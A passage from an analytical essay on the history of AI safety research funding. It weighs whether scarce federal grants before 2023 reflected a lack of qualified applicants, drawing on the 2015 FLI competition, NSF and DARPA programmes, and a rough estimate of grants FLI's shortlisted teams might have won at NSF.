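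FLI's competition matters most for the years before 2023 because it took place at the start of that period. After it, it is hard to argue that a federal programme would have attracted no applicants. The agency-side explanation requires that enough qualified researchers were willing to apply, and in 2015 enough apparently were, at least for a broad call on AI safety. But the competition did not test whether they would have accepted the delays and paperwork of a federal grant, or whether distrust of government would have deterred them, since researchers who distrusted government could still apply to FLI.

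The two later calls did offer government money, and safety researchers took it. But by then ChatGPT had made the risks of AI a mainstream subject, and many more people were working on them. The 800 applications in 2025 are a poor guide to how many a British call would have drawn in 2018.

This problem affects NSF's programme less than its date suggests. Most of its first winners worked on robots, control systems and learning by trial and error, which were established academic subjects well before 2023. DARPA was already funding related work through Assured Autonomy in 2018. An NSF call with the same wording that year would probably have attracted enough applicants, but it would have produced mostly research on the reliability of autonomous machines and only a little on alignment.

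A supporter of the supply-side explanation could answer that the professors who applied to FLI did not have to wait for a federal safety call. They could have sent the same ideas to NSF's general programmes. Suppose the 75 teams that FLI shortlisted had each done so, asked for the average $333,000, and succeeded at NSF's usual rate of 23%. They would have won

75 × 0.23 × $333,000 = $5.7m.

That is close to the $6.6m that Farquhar counted for the whole field in 2016, though the grants would have been spread over several years. The true figure would have been lower, because some of the teams were outside the United States or worked on law and economics, and NSF's reviewers might have been less sympathetic than FLI's. If half the teams had been suitable and those had succeeded at half the usual rate, they would have won about $1.4m. Each proposal would also have taken about 171 hours. Some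 of these professors may have sent NSF similar ideas that it declined.
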